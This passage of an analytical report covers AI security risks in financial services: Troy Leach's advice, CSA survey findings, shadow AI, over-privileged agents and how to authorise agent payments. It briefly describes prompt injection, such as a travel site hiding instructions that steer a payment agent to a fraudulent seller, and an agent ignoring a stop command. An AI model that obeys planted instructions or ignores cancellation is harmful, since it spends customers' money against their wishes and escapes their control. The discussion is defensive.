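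Early use of the matrix looks respectable for a voluntary framework. The Cloud Security Alliance's *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026), which lists Leach first among its contributors, found that 39% of the financial firms surveyed used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 24% used the AICM and 21% used ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework came out two and a half years before CSA's. Another 7% used AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents released in the same month as the matrix. However, CSA was asking about its own product, and firms that answer its surveys are probably more likely than others to use the matrix. Several respondents also said they had built internal standards from parts of different frameworks, so "use" may mean anything from full adoption to borrowing a few controls.

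Card data is also easier to protect than the behaviour of an AI system. A card number has a known format, and a company can trace where it goes. The company can often get rid of the number, which is why Leach told the senators, "If you do not need it, do not store it." A company can't get rid of an AI system's behaviour, because that behaviour is what it is paying for. Leach called generative AI "inherently probabilistic" and said that, unlike ordinary software, it may produce unexpected outputs.

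This affects some controls much more than others. An assessor can check whether the refund agent has permission to read full card numbers, as with any other account. Prompt injection is harder to assess, because a system that passes a set of test attacks may still fail against a new one. The payment card approach therefore suits the safeguards around an AI system better than the AI model itself.

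Model updates make the problem worse. Leach said in 2014 that merchants usually lost compliance through changes they had chosen to make. A company that relies on a provider's model, however, may change nothing and still find that the model behaves differently after an update, a danger Leach raised with Malone. Monitoring settings and logs would catch a change in the agent's permissions, but someone has to keep testing the model to catch a change in its behaviour.

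This difficulty will be greatest for CSA's Catastrophic Risk Annex, a planned set of controls against loss of human oversight. CSA plans to publish the first STAR for AI entries under the annex in the second half of 2027, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026).

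## Data leakage, shadow AI and over-privileged agents

Most of the risks Leach described to Malone in September 2025 come from how companies use AI, and only one requires an attacker. In his 2023 keynote, he focused more on attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection.

### The risks Leach stresses

Leach first discussed reliance on AI decisions that no human checks. Because a model's output is partly random, two customers can get different answers to the same question. He said chatbots had already failed in payments because inventive customers found cases where the answers departed from company policy, though he named no companies. A human reviewer can catch a bad answer before it does harm, but someone who has to approve several hundred refunds an hour has little time to check each one.

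The danger increases when the AI can act. Leach said companies too often secure an employee's login but forget to check what her AI agent can open or run. Suppose a bank clerk is allowed to see only one branch's accounts. The bank connects her agent to the customer database through a service account (a login for software) that can read every branch's accounts, because that was quicker to set up. The clerk can then use the agent to look up customers at other branches. The database log may show only the service account, so the bank might not find out who made the request. Leach called such agents "over-privileged" and said they undermine the least-privilege rules in PCI DSS.

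Data can leak in a similar way when a supplier builds AI into office software, file stores or messaging. An employee who uses a separate chatbot has to copy data into it, and may stop to think first. A built-in assistant can often search every file her account can open, including a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company by mistake. Leach warned that smoother integration increases exposure if a company fails to separate its data and control its use.

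Many of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. As the Cloud Security Alliance explained in its 2026 survey report, the search selects documents by similarity and does not inherently check who may read them, so a developer has to add that check.

Leach's other worry was fake biometrics. A bank may recognise a customer by face or voice, and AI can now imitate both. He thought it unrealistic to assume that defensive AI would always stay ahead of malicious AI. *Payments Expert Troy Leach on Regulations, Cloud and AI* (Delaney, 2023) announced a panel that Leach joined, with AI threats to identification already on its agenda.

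CSA's survey report cites the engineering firm Arup, where a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. The deepfakes fooled a person, not a biometric system. Requiring staff to call back on a known number before any large transfer would help even if deepfake detection never improves.

### Leach's advice on adopting AI

Leach gave Malone four steps for a company that is new to AI:

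1. **Ask why.** He often heard of financial institutions being told to "make this an AI process" with no clear idea of the benefit. He would start with uses that clearly improve security, efficiency or compliance, although he joked that adding "AI" to a budget request seemed to help.
2. **Run a small pilot.** The company should give it enough time, name people to monitor the AI's behaviour, and treat it like any new supplier or system under PCI DSS.
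3. **Test every update.** The company should put a baseline set of questions to each new version of the model and look for unexpected changes.
4. **Write an AI policy.** This can go into the information security policy that PCI DSS already requires.

The baseline test is the most practical of these, but it needs more detail than Leach gave. A model's answers vary even without an update, so one changed answer proves little. A bank could ask each question twenty times before and after an update. If the chatbot stated the refund policy correctly twenty times before and only sixteen times after, someone should investigate. The test should also include questions the chatbot ought to refuse. Running it on a schedule as well as after known updates would catch unannounced ones.

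Leach's order of steps suits a company that can choose when its staff start using AI. At many companies, employees have already started. These companies need at least a short rule on the first day that states which tools staff may use and which data they must never enter. The full policy can wait until the pilot.

### AI-written code and outside suppliers

Leach (2025) had been more pessimistic about attackers three months earlier in *Tracking the Big Shifts in Cybersecurity*, a guest article about the RSA security conference. It appeared on the blog of HUMAN Security, which sells tools to protect payment pages. Many people at the conference expected AI to help defenders more than criminals. Leach wrote, "I wish I shared that hope, but I don't—at least not yet." He thought chatbots such as GhostGPT would help unskilled criminals before security teams learned to use their own AI tools.

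Later data partly support him. IBM (2026) studied 602 breached organisations and reported that attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, up 56% on the year before. However, breaches cost almost $2 million less at companies that used AI and automation in their security operations. IBM sells security tools, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* cautions that the cost factors in IBM's study are associations rather than proven causes. A well-run security team may adopt AI early and also handle breaches well for other reasons.

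Leach expected AI-written code to reach production faster than people thought. He said his colleagues were excited that such code would contain fewer flaws, but he gave no evidence either way. He worried that attackers would more easily find flaws in the code that runs in a shopper's browser, including some not yet listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A shop that waited for a listing would act too late, so he wanted companies to watch for unusual behaviour and respond quickly. He told Malone that AI gave CSA's own developers new ideas, though they might not end up using the code it wrote.

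Outside suppliers also create risk through browser code, because a payment page often loads scripts from several companies. In e-skimming, a criminal plants or alters a script to copy card numbers as customers type them. Since the end of March 2025, PCI DSS has required businesses to authorise the scripts on their payment pages, check that nobody has altered them and monitor for tampering. Leach had heard of attackers who hid code in a shop's "page not found" message, or tricked its AI chatbot into following a malicious link.

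He recommended continuous monitoring of suppliers, with periodic audits. He was more hopeful about AI here and thought it could keep better records of the components in a company's software than people had, though he added that "it was a low bar to step over anyway." These suggestions are reasonable. HUMAN Security had a commercial interest in publishing the ones about payment pages.

### CSA's 2026 survey

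CSA's best evidence of how financial firms see these risks is its survey *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026*, released in June 2026. Leach was a lead author, according to CSA's press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance as Autonomous Systems* (2026).

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) collected 340 online responses to its *State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services* survey between 15 January and 1 March 2026. It recruited people through its membership, its financial services working group, partner organisations and industry events. The invitation offered a prize draw for gift cards and a CSA exam token. Of the respondents, 37% came from banks and credit unions and 19% from financial technology companies. The rest came from organisations including insurers, investment managers, cloud providers and regulators. CSA advises readers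 to treat the results as "directional indicators" rather than precise measures of the industry.

The survey asked respondents for their three greatest security risks when using AI.

| Risk | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means | 61% |
| Excessive permissions or weak authorisation for agents and tools | 33% |
| Unauthorised access through RAG connectors or retrieval tools | 27% |
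| Disclosure through the model's behaviour, such as leaked training data | 23% |
| Lack of monitoring or an audit trail | 23% |
| Exposed passwords, keys or other credentials | 19% |
| Prompt injection or jailbreaks | 19% |
| Deepfakes and other AI-assisted social engineering | 16% |
| Data poisoning | 10% |
| Theft of the model | 3% |

CSA concluded that AI risk is "primarily a data problem". The survey answers fit Leach's emphasis on data and access, but they measure what people worry about, and the options overlap. Data leakage is a kind of harm, while prompt injection and excessive permissions are ways of causing it. An attack that uses prompt injection to make an over-privileged agent reveal customer records involves all three, but someone who fears that attack might tick only "leakage". The low score for prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that companies can give it lower priority.

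The survey also found that 62% of respondents' organisations used AI agents, which CSA defined broadly enough to include simple bots. Of those organisations, 55% had a human actively overseeing the agents' work, 33% let agents act alone in low-risk cases, and 5% let them act alone on critical matters. CSA combines the last two groups to report that 38% of users grant "conditional or high autonomy", which is about 24% of all respondents. The 5% represents only about ten people, too few to support CSA calling it "an early systemic-risk indicator".

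Twenty percent reported AI-related security incidents, and another 21% did not know whether they had had any. Nearly a third of respondents skipped the question, perhaps because of rules on reporting incidents. If the percentages cover only those who answered, fewer than fifty people reported an incident. Those who skipped it may have had more or fewer incidents than those who answered. The sponsor, Anjuna, has made the result sound worse by adding the two percentages together. Its *When Your AI Agents are Making Decisions Within Today’s Security Framework* advertises that 41% "have either confirmed or are unsure about" incidents.

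Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents. The software uses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data during processing. The report suggests confidential computing several times as a possible answer, without showing that respondents had asked for it, and an Anjuna collaborator is among the contributors. This is a good reason to be careful with the recommendations, though it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

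CSA used its own AI agent to identify seven trends in the survey results, and human experts reviewed the work. That analysis includes the claim that financial institutions "have deployed AI faster than they have secured it", which the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported as the authors' main conclusion. The claim is plausible, but the survey did not measure how well anyone had secured their AI.

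The report's summary also wrongly puts strong or moderate support from senior leaders at 91%. The detailed results are 43% strong and 38% moderate, which makes 81%. Another 16% reported limited or no meaningful support, so 91% is impossible. CSA's own press release repeats the 91%, so the error is not only in the copy on Anjuna's website. The question was about support for cloud security, so the answers are weak evidence of leaders' attitudes to securing AI.

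### Shadow AI and data from breaches

CSA gave no percentage for shadow AI, but several respondents described in their comments how employees used unapproved tools on sensitive financial data. One security chief knew of staff who had put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them, unaware of their firm's AI policy. The security team quickly noticed. Leach's fourth step would not have prevented this without training, since the firm already had a policy. He had suggested to Malone that AI could adapt security training to each department's work, which might help.

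Another respondent's company had set up a central AI gateway that all approved AI use passes through. A gateway can check prompts for card numbers or customer records, block them and keep a log. It also gives employees a permitted way to use AI, which is probably more effective than a ban. But it can't filter data it doesn't recognise, and 26% of respondents named poor data classification and immature policies as a barrier to better cloud security. It also can't detect an employee photographing a screen and uploading the picture from her own phone.

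Verizon's annual breach report draws on detected behaviour rather than opinions. According to the National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices and 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. Shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action detected, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Verizon (2026) used data from 2025, the year in which Leach gave his interview. The figures support his concern about everyday use, although using a personal account does not necessarily leak confidential information.

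IBM's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that shadow AI incidents rose from 20% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. But ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* describes the 20% as organisations that had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Fewer than half of the 2026 incidents involved lost or compromised data, so if IBM counted only breaches in 2025 and all incidents in 2026, the real increase is smaller than it looks.

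IBM's evidence supports Leach more strongly on over-privileged systems. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about a fifth of the organisations studied had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of these lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all the organisations used such controls on AI models and data, so the 92% should be compared with roughly 60%, which is still a large gap. The most common causes of the attacks were familiar, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services.

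In the same study, incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, which is a reason not to neglect it. Neither IBM nor Verizon can show how often a typical bank loses data through AI. IBM studied only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so the similarity between its one-in-five figure and CSA's 20% is probably a coincidence.

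### An agent with $600 to spend

Access becomes a harder problem when an agent can spend a customer's money. In CSA's survey, 85% of respondents expected consumers to use agents that make payments without their real-time involvement, and 65% thought this would require an entirely new model of authorisation. According to the survey report, Visa had already completed hundreds of payments by agents by December 2025, and Mastercard had extended its Agent Pay service to all American cardholders by that year's holiday season.

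Banks usually rely on evidence that a person approved a payment at a particular moment, for example by entering a code. With an agent, the customer approves a goal and the agent chooses the purchase later. The Cloud Security Alliance's unsigned article *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the cheapest refundable flight under $600". It raises questions about what she has authorised and for how long, how she can revoke it, and which logs would prove that the agent obeyed. It suggests narrow permissions, time limits and extra approval for risky actions, but does not show how these would apply to the flight purchase.

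Suppose the customer wants to fly to Chicago next Thursday for no more than $600. She has authorised one ticket, which is much narrower than permission to spend $600. The agent's software has to turn her request into limits a computer can check: one purchase, from an airline or approved travel agency, for no more than $600. If the fare is $580 and her suitcase costs another $40, the agent should ask her before buying. Her bank can enforce the basic limits by issuing a single-use card number. It can't normally enforce "cheapest" or "refundable", because a payment request includes the price and the seller but not the other flights on offer.

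Her permission should end when the agent buys a ticket, or at midnight if it finds nothing suitable. Without a deadline, the agent might book a flight on Wednesday night, after she has decided to drive. If the permission also continued after the first purchase, the agent could find a cheaper fare the next day and buy a second ticket before getting a refund for the first.

To revoke the permission early, she needs a cancel button that both stops the agent and disables the card number at the bank. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because it may be faulty and ignore the instruction, or it may already have passed the job to another company's agent. If the purchase has gone through, she will have to ask the airline for a refund.

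Suppose she disputes a charge of $590. The bank would need her request, the limits the software derived from it, the agent's identity, and the times of the approval, the purchase and any cancellation. It would also need the list of flights the agent saw, with their prices and refund terms. If that list includes a refundable ticket for $540 that met all her conditions, the agent broke its instructions. The company that runs the agent will hold most of these records and may have to pay if she wins, so the bank should keep its own copy of the request with her digital signature. Even complete records may not settle whether "refundable" includes a ticket that the airline will exchange only for a voucher.

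The limits would also reduce the damage from prompt injection. A malicious travel site could hide instructions on its page for the agent to buy from a fraudulent seller. The bank might refuse the payment because the seller is not on the approved list, and at worst the customer would lose $600. But a spending limit does not protect her passport number or airline account details, so the agent needs a separate rule about which sites may receive them.
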